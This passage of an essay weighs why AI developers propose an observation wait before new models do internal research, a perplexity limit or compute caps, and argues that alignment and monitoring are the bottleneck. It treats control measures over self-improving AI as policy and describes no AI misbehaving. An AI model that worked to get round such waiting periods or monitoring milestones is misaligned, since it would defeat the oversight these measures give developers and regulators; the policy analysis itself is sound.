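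Commercial interest could explain some details of these plans. Keeping the newest model out of research for fourteen days doesn't affect Anthropic's sales. Meta is the developer that has talked about moving compute away from research, and it may have the least to lose, since Leicht says cynics consider it better at selling products than at making breakthroughs. No developer has volunteered to take compute from paying customers. But a perplexity limit could stop OpenAI from training its next base model, and a legal waiting period would most hurt a company whose models already do much of its research, such as Anthropic. OpenAI has only suggested its limit, however, and has so far given up nothing for it except information.

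Amodei's views on federal law also count against the idea that he is trying to prevent a legal cap on compute. Mowshowitz reports that he wants federal law to set a minimum that states may exceed in most areas, and that he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company determined to avoid a cap would want federal law to override state law, since California could otherwise pass a cap of its own.

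Fear of rivals explains the length of Anthropic's wait better than it explains why Anthropic chose a wait over a compute cap. Amodei wrote that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that an observation period of 60 to 90 days would by itself delay Anthropic's progress to automated research by about two months, which is most of such a lead, while a 14-day period would delay it by about two weeks. The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models, so at least one competitor was already doing what Anthropic had decided to delay. But a loose compute cap could also have slowed Anthropic by two weeks, so fear of rivals gives it no reason to prefer a wait to a cap.

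The belief that alignment is the bottleneck best fits the type of measure the developers propose. Pachocki's limit would change once researchers found a better way to monitor AI. Amodei's capability thresholds would let a company continue once its safety and security caught up, and Anthropic's wait leaves its alignment researchers free to study a new model from the first day. Some alignment researchers would have to compete for rationed chips under Larsen and Dean's broad definition of capabilities research. This is a reason to write the cap differently, but not necessarily to do without one. Congress could let the cap rise from 15% to 20% when developers reached the monitoring milestone Pachocki has in mind, and exempt alignment work that an auditor approved.
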